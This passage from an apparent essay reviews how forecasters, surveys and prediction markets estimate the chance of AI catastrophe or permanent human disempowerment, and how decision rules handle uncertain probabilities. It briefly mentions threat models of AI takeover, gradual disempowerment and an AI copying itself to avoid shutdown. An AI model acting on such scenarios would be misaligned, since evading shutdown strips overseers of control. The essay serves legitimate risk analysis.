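The obvious way to reach one of these is through a huge catastrophe. You multiply the chance of the catastrophe by the chance that people fail to recover from it. But people could also hand over one decision after another to AI systems, each time for a good reason, until they no longer had any realistic way to take the decisions back. Everyone might be alive and prosperous throughout. The full calculation therefore needs a second term:

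P(permanent loss) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without catastrophe)

Sienicki and Sienicki insist that anyone who drops the second term must explicitly assume that it is zero. They don't estimate any of these probabilities, but invented numbers show why the term could matter. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe and a 25% chance that people never recover from it, which gives 5%. If there is also a 10% chance of gradual, permanent loss of influence in the 80% of cases without a catastrophe, that adds 8%. More than half of the 13% total then comes from the branch without a catastrophe, which is easier to forget.

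Carlsmith's chain mostly leaves this branch out, because his fourth premise requires more than a trillion dollars of damage from power-seeking AIs. Growiec and Prettner's chain includes it, because they count it as a takeover when people voluntarily give up power to keep up with competitors.

Sienicki and Sienicki don't assume that the parts of their calculation are independent. The same institutions might protect people from all three outcomes or from none, so you can't find the chance of avoiding all three by multiplying the chances of avoiding each.

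### The branch for everything else

Even a careful author can't list every possibility, so a complete partition usually needs a category for whatever the author missed. *AI Survival Stories* mentions that one could add "other survival stories" and leaves this to the reader. Adding a fifth layer with a 50% chance of holding would halve any of the paper's estimates.

Yudkowsky included such a category when he set up the market on Manifold about why AI might have an okay outcome, which for him means at least 20% of the best attainable value. He wrote 15 possible explanations, and added an option for something wonderful that none of them describes well. In February 2026, these were the leading options:

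| Reason for an okay outcome | Price |
|---|---|
| Training on human data and feedback just works, and produces an AI that is reliably kind | 19% |
| Progress is gradual enough for people to solve each problem before it becomes deadly | 18% |
| Something wonderful that isn't on the list | 16% |
| Ordinary alignment work turns out to be easier than Yudkowsky expects | 9% |
| AI does people's alignment research for them | 9% |

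These prices are conditional on an okay outcome, so they add up to about 100% however unlikely that outcome is. The first option has a 15% chance of happening if the chance of an okay outcome is 80%, but only a 1% chance if the chance of an okay outcome is 5%.

Nobody can check the 16% by thinking harder about what the category contains, because it contains the outcomes nobody thought to list. A forecaster could look at how often earlier lists of this kind turned out to be incomplete, but there is no record of past superintelligences. Still, the traders saw a large gap in a list by someone who has thought about the question for decades.

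### Longer lists, higher totals

Yudkowsky attached a warning to the market that people tend to give a category more probability when it is split into many parts and the alternative is left whole. He had listed 15 ways for things to go well and none of the ways for them to go badly, and he didn't want anyone to conclude that a good outcome was likely because it had so many entries.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler documented this effect in 1994. They asked some people how likely it was that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and the average answer was 58%. Others gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, which averaged 22%, 18% and 33%, for a total of 73%. The two descriptions cover the same deaths, but naming a specific cause reminds people of cases they overlook when they hear only "natural causes".

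When people judge each category separately, their estimates add up to a total that is too high, or at least higher than the estimate they would have given for the whole. They are not counting categories, as happens with the hundred-way partitions that make good futures look rare.

The effect can also raise estimates of bad outcomes. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the transition to advanced AI has gone very badly, and considers scenarios that could have led there. This is a good way to find dangers that people otherwise miss. But if you estimated the chance of each scenario and added them up, you would probably get a higher figure than if you had started with a list of ways to succeed. To limit the problem, you can divide good and bad outcomes in similar detail, or estimate the chance of the whole category first and make the estimates for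 its parts add up to that figure.

One trader, or perhaps Yudkowsky himself, turned his warning into a joke by adding an option to another copy of Manifold's market. In that option, if you break the okay outcomes into lots of categories, reality is very impressed and gives them more probability. It had a price of 3%.

### Why the prices are weak evidence

On a good prediction market, people who know more make money from people who know less, which pushes prices toward the truth. This works best when the market settles soon and everyone can agree on the result. Traders in this market bet play money on a question that might take decades to settle. In a comment under the market, one trader advised another to sell and use the money "on things that resolve sooner".

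A few traders can also move the prices a lot. In December 2025, when 585 people had traded, Manifold showed a 33% chance that the reason would be an AI whose strange, unintended goals happened to fill the universe with cheerful life. Two months later, after eight more people had traded, it showed 1.3%. Over the same period, the price of "something wonderful" rose from 8% to 16%. No discovery about AI explains such swings, so the 16% is best read as meaning only that the chance is not negligible.

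Some traders aren't trying to forecast. Krantz, a frequent trader, said he bets mainly to get information to people who influence research. In Manifold's twin version of the market, where users write the options, the leading options at one point were a "truth economy" that Krantz promotes, at 15%, and "Eliezer finally listens to Krantz", at 14%.

Another trader complained that you can't collect your winnings if you're dead. This is less of a problem here than it seems, because every option in this market is a reason for a good outcome, and death wouldn't make any of them pay better than the others. Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* describes markets where it is a much bigger problem. In one, traders bet on how AI will kill everyone, if it does, so nobody who picked the right answer would live to collect. The favorite was AI gradually monopolizing resources, with an engineered pandemic second.

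## What forecasters say and how their forecasts have fared

Surveys avoid some of the problems of these markets. Respondents don't have to survive a disaster to get paid, and nobody can move the result by placing a lot of bets. But a survey about the distant future can't reward people for being right either. How seriously to take an answer depends on who gave it, how they understood the question, and how accurate such people's past forecasts have been.

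### Five outcomes for advanced AI

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, in the largest survey of the field up to that time (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, October 2025). They asked the researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of this on humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

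Asking for a whole distribution shows differences that a single question would miss. Someone who puts 50% on "extremely good" and 50% on "extremely bad" and someone who puts 100% on "neutral" might both say they expect AI to be neither good nor bad on average, but only the first has much reason to want precautions.

Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5%, and the mean was 9% because a minority gave much higher figures. About two-thirds thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Most of those who thought bad outcomes more likely gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

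These answers date from when ChatGPT was less than a year old. The respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. But the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. Each month the institute surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

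In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, each panelist answers many of the questions with a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the answer. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) fit a curve to each person's numbers and then pool the curves. The pooled curve is wide partly because individuals are unsure and partly because they disagree. Suppose one forecaster expects a score of 40 and another expects 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. Each forecast has a variance (the standard deviation squared) of 100. The two forecasts are each 10 points from their average, which adds another 100, so the pooled variance is 200.

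The real panel is much like this example. Each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation in the forecasts, and disagreement between experts accounted for 51%. If you rely on one expert's range, you will probably be much too confident.

In Wave 8, from April and May 2026, panelists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale of technological importance devised by Nate Silver. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts on average gave a 35% chance that AI would be a "technology of the century", like electricity, by 2040. They gave 24% to the next level up, which includes agriculture, 11% to the top level, which includes the rise of humans, and the remaining 30% to lower levels. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers, but nine months earlier they had most often rated "technology of the decade",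 like credit cards, as the most likely level.

The scale measures how much AI will matter, not whether it will be good for people. The rise of humans, for example, was good for humans but terrible for many other large mammals.

Wave 9, from May and June 2026, covered harm from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI by then matches or beats the best people at mental and physical tasks, the estimates are 5% and 10%. Experts thought smaller disasters much more likely, with a 62% chance that by 2050 an event driven by AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage.

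The next wave covered benefits. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects American life expectancy to rise from 79 to 95 by 2100 if progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Experts expect them to kill 500,000 a year by 2050 after rapid progress and 1.65 million after slow progress. They also expect rich economies to grow 5% a year in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% recently. But forecasters expect life satisfaction to stay almost flat.

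A forecaster can give a median forecast of 95 for life expectancy and a 10% chance of mass death without contradiction. A median is the middle of a distribution, so the worst tenth of the possibilities hardly affects it. You therefore can't learn much about the risk of disaster from optimistic median forecasts, however many benefits they cover.

### Estimates from people who work on AI risk

Before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders of work on threats to humanity's survival, 59 attendees estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Even within this group, answers varied widely. Half fell between 14% and 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

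They disagreed less about dates. Their median year for a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, which should make it easier to meet. But the median LEAP expert gave only an 80% chance that most panelists would agree AGI existed before 2100 and, if so, a median date of 2050. Together, these forecasts imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

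The November forecast from Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project points to an even earlier date, 2027. It concerns when AI arrives, not how things turn out, but it shows how fast a wide distribution can move. In January, Lifland's 80% range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from 2028 to 2165, which implies about a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2028. By November, he and his colleagues gave a 35 to 65% chance of much the same thing.

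### Different people and different events

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, where the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people about dangers to humanity and had them try to persuade each other. The table below shows the median estimates, as listed by Grace and colleagues, of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, alongside the later estimates.

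| Who answered | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines that outdo people at every task have an extremely bad effect in the long run | 5% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% after slow progress, 10% after rapid progress |
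| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |

One person could consistently give most of these answers. If AI quickly kills everyone, it has also killed more than 10% of people, so the probability of the broader event must be at least as high. The summit's question didn't mention AI, so its 25% includes nuclear war and all other causes. Attendees also understood "disempowerment" differently. One wouldn't count a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if today's kind of humans were gone. Another put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment much more likely, but not necessarily bad. The two estimates from 2022, however, are for the same event, so the eightfold gap between them is a real disagreement.

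The other big difference is who is in the sample. People who think AI is harmless rarely work on AI safety, and people who think AGI is a century away have less reason to start now. A survey of safety leaders is therefore bound to produce high estimates of risk and early dates for AGI. One critic guessed that the people invited to the summit represented perhaps 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety.

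Grace and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by revealing little about their survey's subject until people had agreed to take part. Only 15% of the researchers they contacted took part, but Grace and colleagues found no sign that the rest would have answered very differently. Just 10% of respondents had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI.

Respondents who had thought more about the risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Perhaps the arguments are convincing once people study them, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study them. Cowen would suspect that these respondents had talked themselves into their higher estimates. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

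### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 survey, some respondents predicted when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others predicted when they could perform every occupation. The combined forecasts reached 50% probability in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations. The dates should be closer together, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

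The form of the question also affected the forecasts. Respondents asked for the year by which there would be a 50% chance of machines that can do every task put it 17 years away. Those asked for the probability for particular years put the same milestone 34 years away.

Wording can matter even more when probabilities are small. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked college graduates about the chance of human extinction from AI. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in odds, after seeing examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. These people evidently had no number in mind beforehand and relied on the format to choose one.

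AI researchers' answers seem to vary less, at least when only the description of the event changes. Grace and colleagues asked three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. But nobody in that survey saw the lightning examples, so it isn't clear how much those would have changed their answers.

### The dispute over the panel's scenarios

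To combine LEAP's risk estimates of 2% after slow progress and 10% after rapid progress into one figure, you need to know how likely each kind of progress is. The panel's first wave seemed to provide those probabilities. Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 28% chance to slow progress by 2030 and a 23% chance to rapid progress, which leaves 49% for moderate progress. If the risk after moderate progress is between 2% and 10%, the overall risk is between about 4% and 8%.

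However, the experts had predicted what percentage of panelists would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened, which is different from the probability of the scenario. An expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. An expert who saw a 23% chance of an explosion in AI so obvious that every panelist would call it rapid, and expected nobody to call it rapid otherwise, might answer 23% because that was the average share they expected, or 0% because that was the most likely share.

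Critics raised this in November 2025. One compared it to treating a prediction that a candidate will get 55% of the vote as a 55% chance that the candidate will win. One of the panel report's authors initially defended the method, partly because it lets the organizers reward good answers to a question with no objective result. The institute then changed its description to match what panelists had been asked. The critics were right, so the 4 to 8% above is not a usable estimate.

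They also complained that the "slow" scenario wasn't slow. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. Panelists had no slower option. The author replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the logical objection, but calling that much progress "slow" probably still influenced what people regarded as normal.

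### How the 2022 tournament turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Four of the questions concerned AI's performance on three benchmarks and on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high school students. Experts had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July.

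Someone who underestimated how fast language models would improve was likely to get all four forecasts wrong, so the four misses should count as little more than one big mistake.

The experts also expected too much of green technology. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air by a factor of 60, and superforecasters by a factor of 32. So the experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected technology in general to advance quickly, which happened to be true of AI.

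Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat the simple rules of assuming that nothing would change or that current trends would continue. The no-change rule did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend.

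Participants' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of any of the long-run risks. People who thought AI might well kill everyone were about as accurate on short-run questions as people who thought it almost certainly wouldn't. The organizers had hoped that short-run accuracy would help decide whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it didn't.

### Forecasts for 2025

In another test, 421 survey respondents forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. They were mostly early in their careers and unusually worried, with three-quarters giving more than a 10% chance that advanced AI would have extremely bad results. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared their median forecasts with what happened.

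| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
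| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, especially given that the best FrontierMath score rose from 2% shortly before the survey to 24% soon after it opened. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Part of the error on revenue came from the survey, which gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. The true figure was about $6.4 billion, but someone who started there and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. OpenAI also raised its rating, from "medium" to "high", of the risk that its models could help people make biological or chemical weapons. The forecasters had given this only a 30% chance.

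People who expected human-level AI by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those of people who expected it later. That makes sense if the two groups disagree less about next year's test scores than about what high scores lead to.

LEAP's experts were more cautious about mathematics. In mid-2025, their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of the year was 31%, well below the actual 40.7%. The forecast illustrates why ranges are more useful than medians alone, because the typical expert also gave a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, which put the result just inside their range.

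### Two Millennium problems in one year

In August and September 2025, LEAP's experts estimated the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives medians of 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved one about a year after the survey. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026, that some 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem after 88 hours of work. The Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

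The experts thought it more likely than not that AI would do this by 2040, and it has, so they did not miss by 14 years. The forecast to compare with the event is the 10% chance they gave for the end of 2027. Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so this is a moderately bad miss for the median expert. It is hardly a miss for the top quarter, who gave at least even odds by 2030.

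The question's formal wording is stricter than its headline. The question resolves "yes" only if there are credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, that AI found a solution or that people found one with substantial help from AI. If AI only helped, a majority of five specialists must also agree that its contribution was original and important and probably couldn't have been produced without AI. The institute doesn't have to award the prize, which its rules, as MathWorld describes them, allow only after a solution has been in print for at least two years. Many of the panelists who gave low estimates cited this delay, so some of them may have been forecasting whether the prize would be awarded instead of whether a solution would be found.

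Their other main argument was based on the historical record. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in 25 years, a rate of 4% a year. Over the roughly 27 months from the survey to the end of 2027, that gives about 9%, almost exactly the panel's median. This is a sensible starting point, but it assumes that the people working on the problems will be about as capable as before, which was the point in dispute.

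Optimists had more specific evidence. They cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. They were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, although a different company solved it first. An expert on the other side quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about these problems. Expertise in mathematics evidently didn't guarantee a good forecast of what AI would do in the field.

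On the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), only 17 forecasters gave a median of December 2035 for a harder version of the question, which requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude's work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof might not count even after publication.

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 did worse. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. AI solved such a problem in about 2026, so for the predicted gap to be right, it would have had to write a bestseller in about 2006.

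### Task length at the end of 2026

METR, the evaluator whose estimate of Anthropic's progress changed Lifland and colleagues' forecasts, also measures the length of the software tasks AI can do. It defines a task's length as the time human experts take to do it, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds 80% of the time. When Wave 8 opened on April 20, 2026, the record was about an hour and a half. The median expert predicted it would reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters predicted 3.5 hours, and members of the public predicted 3 hours.

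On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That exceeded the public's forecast for December and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Anthropic had released newer models by mid-June, so the year-end forecasts from experts, superforecasters and the public were very probably all too low, and averaging them wouldn't have helped.

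### What near-term results say about the long run

In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds about the year 2100. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 skeptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

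One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar organization would conclude that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants said in advance how each answer would change their estimates. For a typical pair of participants, learning the answer would on average shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

The institute illustrates how much the answer to a good question could change a skeptic's estimate. A skeptic who starts at 1% and sees a 20% chance of an alarming result might go up to 3.4% if it happens and down to 0.4% if it doesn't. Weighted by their probabilities, the two estimates still average 1%, because you can't expect in advance to become more worried. The alarming result would more than triple the skeptic's estimate but leave it far below 20%.

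Most of the forecasts that have been checked so far were about how fast AI improves. The results help show which of LEAP's two scenarios is closer to the truth, and recent ones clearly favor the faster scenario. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% in that scenario and 2% in the slower one. But benchmark scores are very weak evidence about whether the 10% is right, because that depends on what goals very capable systems will have and whether people can control them.

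Faster progress should probably also worry the skeptics more than their low estimates suggest. They gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100, about the same as the worried group. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future much later, with a median of 2450 compared with the worried group's 2045. They gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, compared with 40% for the worried group.

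Much of the skeptics' optimism about this century comes from believing that the dangerous period is far away. If AI advances faster than they expect, some of their 30% should move to before 2100. How much should move depends on why they thought a delay would help. If they thought it would only postpone the danger, most of the 30% should move. If they thought people would use the extra centuries to make AI safe, the total should also rise.

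A good record of predicting survival isn't very reassuring either, because nobody would be left to record a wrong prediction. The record of past inventions has the same problem. Testing whether a forecaster can recognize when a rare disaster is coming requires many questions about rare events that sometimes do happen, such as pandemics and financial crashes.

AI could make such tests much cheaper. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers need to find out how their accuracy declines on other kinds of question. One kind is the conditional forecast, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. The estimates that assume slow or rapid progress are also conditional forecasts, but at most one of those conditions will come true, so nobody will be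 able to score both.

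## Planning when no probability is trusted

People who trust none of these forecasts still have to decide what to do about AI. The classic account of their situation is *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), by the economist Frank Knight. He used "risk" for cases where people know how often each result occurs in a group of similar cases, and "uncertainty" for cases where they don't, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to such a group. An insurer that covers 10,000 similar houses and expects about 20 to burn down each year faces a risk. People planning for superintelligence face uncertainty, because they have no record of similar cases to show how often each outcome occurs.

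Knight conceded that the distinction makes no practical difference to a single decision considered alone. A person who has to act turns a hunch into something like "three chances in ten" and treats it like any other odds. But he thought sensible people rarely see a gamble as completely isolated, because they will face others and the results partly even out. He made an exception for decisions that put someone's whole fortune or life at stake.

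Knight's methods for coping with uncertainty include grouping many cases together and spreading losses over many people. He thought it better for two men to lose one eye each than for one man to lose both. Neither method helps with extinction, which would happen only once and to everybody. Knight also suggested learning to predict better, gaining more control over the future and choosing activities that involve less uncertainty, all of which are still possible with AI.

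### Ranges instead of single numbers

An imprecise probability is a range or set of probabilities, used when the evidence doesn't single out one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) illustrates the case for them with an example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, because they know the chance of red is 1/3. They would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", because they know the chance of "blue or yellow" is 2/3.

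No single probability for blue fits both choices, because preferring red to blue implies that red is more likely. Yellow wins in both of the other bets, so preferring "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that blue is more likely. But if the chance of blue could be anything from 0 to 2/3, both choices make sense for someone who dislikes unknown odds. Some experiments have found this pattern less often than is usually assumed, and people who choose this way may just suspect a trick.

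Critics reply that every decision is a kind of bet, so your choices reveal a single probability whether or not you admit to having one. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if the US Congress passes a law by 2030 that requires AI developers to get a license. If you have to name one price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket, and you say $30, you are treating the chance that the law passes as 30%.

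The philosopher Mark Kaplan answered that being forced to name a number doesn't give you a reason for choosing it. He called the demand for a number "false precision". Left to yourself, you might buy the ticket for $10 or less, sell it for $60 or more, and do neither at prices in between. Being undecided is also different from thinking that two options are equally good. An extra dollar of salary would settle the choice between two jobs if they seemed exactly equal to you, but not if you just couldn't decide between them.

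Kaplan seems right about beliefs, but someone with a range of probabilities still needs a way to choose. A commenter on *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* would first try giving one probability and stating how easily it would change, such as "20%, but a month of research could easily double it". Other people then know not to take the number too seriously, and you can still use it to make a decision.

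A range can also be too wide to be useful. If you say that the chance of catastrophe could be anything from 0 to 100%, no ordinary evidence will narrow the range, because it can't change a probability of exactly 0 or 100%. A range of 1 to 40% does respond to evidence. An observation ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one would move the range to about 9 to 87%.

### One decision, three rules

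Suppose a government has to choose between going ahead with superintelligence and waiting. Going ahead is worth 100 if it turns out well and −1,000 if it ends in catastrophe, which has probability p. Waiting is worth only 60 if things turn out well, because the benefits arrive later, but researchers use the time to cut the probability of catastrophe to p/4. These payoffs are invented, and different ones could change the answer. The expected values are:

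Going ahead: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p

Waiting: 60(1 − p/4) − 1,000(p/4) = 60 − 265p

Going ahead has the higher expected value only if p is below 40/835, or about 4.8%.

| Probability of catastrophe if the government goes ahead | Expected value of going ahead | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 57 |
| 4.8% | 47 | 47 |
| 20% | −120 | 7 |
| 40% | −340 | −46 |

Now suppose the government's advisers can only say that p is between 1% and 40%. The government could ask them for a best guess and act on it. If they say 3%, it should go ahead, and if they say 20%, it should wait. This rule always gives an answer, but the answer depends on a number that nobody trusts.

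As with Bertrand's chords, the share of the range that favors waiting depends on how you measure it. In percentage points, only about a tenth of the range lies below 4.8%, so most of it favors waiting. But if you measure the range in doublings, from 1% to 2% to 4% and so on, more than two-fifths of it lies below 4.8%.

A more cautious rule is to compare the options at the probability that is worst for each, which here is 40% for both. Waiting then has an expected value of −46 and going ahead −340, so the government should wait.

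A more permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected value for at least one probability in the range. Going ahead is best at 1% and waiting is best at 40%, so the government may do either. Critics call this paralysis. Defenders reply that the evidence doesn't settle the question and that a rule shouldn't hide this. The government could still choose on other grounds, such as which decision would be easier to reverse.

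*Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares these rules, under the names maximal expected utility, Γ-maximin and E-admissibility, with several others, including maximality. Maximality rejects an option only if some other option beats it at every probability in the range. It agrees with the permissive rule when there are two options, but the two rules can disagree about a compromise between them. Suppose the government could also proceed at half speed, for a payoff of 70 and a catastrophe probability of p/2. This beats waiting only if p is below 3.7% and beats going ahead only if p is above 5.3%, so it is never the best of the three. The permissive rule therefore excludes it, but maximality allows it because neither alternative is better across the whole range.

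Which option the worst-case rule favors depends on which bad possibilities you include. Suppose waiting might let a careless rival build superintelligence first, so the probability of catastrophe after waiting could be as high as 45%. The worst expected value of waiting is then −417, and the rule now favors going ahead. A stricter version would forbid any option whose expected value might be negative. In the original example, that would forbid both going ahead and waiting, although the government has to do one or the other.

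The philosopher Adam Elga found a further problem with making decisions one at a time. Suppose someone is offered two bets on a coin of completely unknown bias. One wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails, and the other wins 15 on tails and loses 10 on heads. Taking both guarantees a gain of 5, but a person who judges each bet separately by its worst case refuses both. Elga at first argued that no rule for imprecise probabilities could require taking at least one of the bets, but he later acknowledged that some can.

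Governments could make a similar mistake with AI. A law that helps only if AI advances quickly and another that helps only if it advances slowly might each look too risky on its own, even if passing both would be better than passing neither.

### Testing a plan against several scenarios

Planners can also leave probabilities aside and ask how a plan would do in several futures. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend this to governments in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report published in April by the research organization RAND. They review expert surveys, prediction markets, models based on computing power, and extrapolations of past trends. They used language models to write most of the text and checked it themselves.

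Sarma and colleagues found that all these methods had shifted toward earlier dates for AGI. They consider the shift a robust signal but have little confidence in any specific date. Nobody can check a forecaster's record on AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Benchmarks quickly stop being useful, sometimes because the questions end up in training data. A few small teams built the most influential models, and independent researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results.

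Forecasts can also change what happens. Moore's law began as an observation about the progress of computer chips, but companies planned around it for fear of falling behind. Similarly, a forecast that AGI will arrive soon can attract investment that speeds up its development.

Sarma and colleagues therefore advise governments to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning around one estimate. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They look for scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to handle. A probability alone is also not much help in choosing a policy, because you can know that there is a 20% chance of a disaster without knowing whether anything you do would change it.

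To test a plan, you write down several scenarios, estimate how well it and the alternatives would do in each, and look for scenarios where it fails badly. The scores below are invented and out of 10. The last column gives each plan's largest shortfall from the best plan for the same scenario.

| Plan | Superintelligence in 2028 | Superintelligence in 2045 | Progress stalls | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
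| Impose strict limits now | 8 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Do nothing until the danger is obvious | 1 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| Build the ability to test AI and prepare limits for later | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2 |

Building the ability to test AI is the best plan in only one scenario, but it doesn't do badly in any of them. Sarma and colleagues favor investments of this kind, including technical expertise in government, systems for tracking AI's abilities, and forums for international coordination. They think other policies depend on particular assumptions. For example, strict safety rules in the near term make sense only if AGI will come early, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if there will be time to react.

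They also want governments to decide in advance which events should make them reconsider their policies, such as AI systems completing, without help, software projects that take several weeks, or AI automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against tying an automatic response to such events, since AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable and policy hardly changed. That history could equally be a reason to commit to a response beforehand, because a government that only promises to reconsider may do nothing.

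The biggest weakness of this method is that the list may leave out the scenario that happens. Suppose you add one in which superintelligence arrives within six months. Strict limits might score 9 and both other plans 1, because nobody would have finished building the ability to test AI. The plan that looked safest would then have a largest shortfall of 8, and strict limits would have the smallest, still at 7. Sarma and colleagues admit that many of their proposed preparations would come too late if AGI arrives very soon. They also mostly assume that AI keeps progressing and don't work out in detail what would happen if it stalled.

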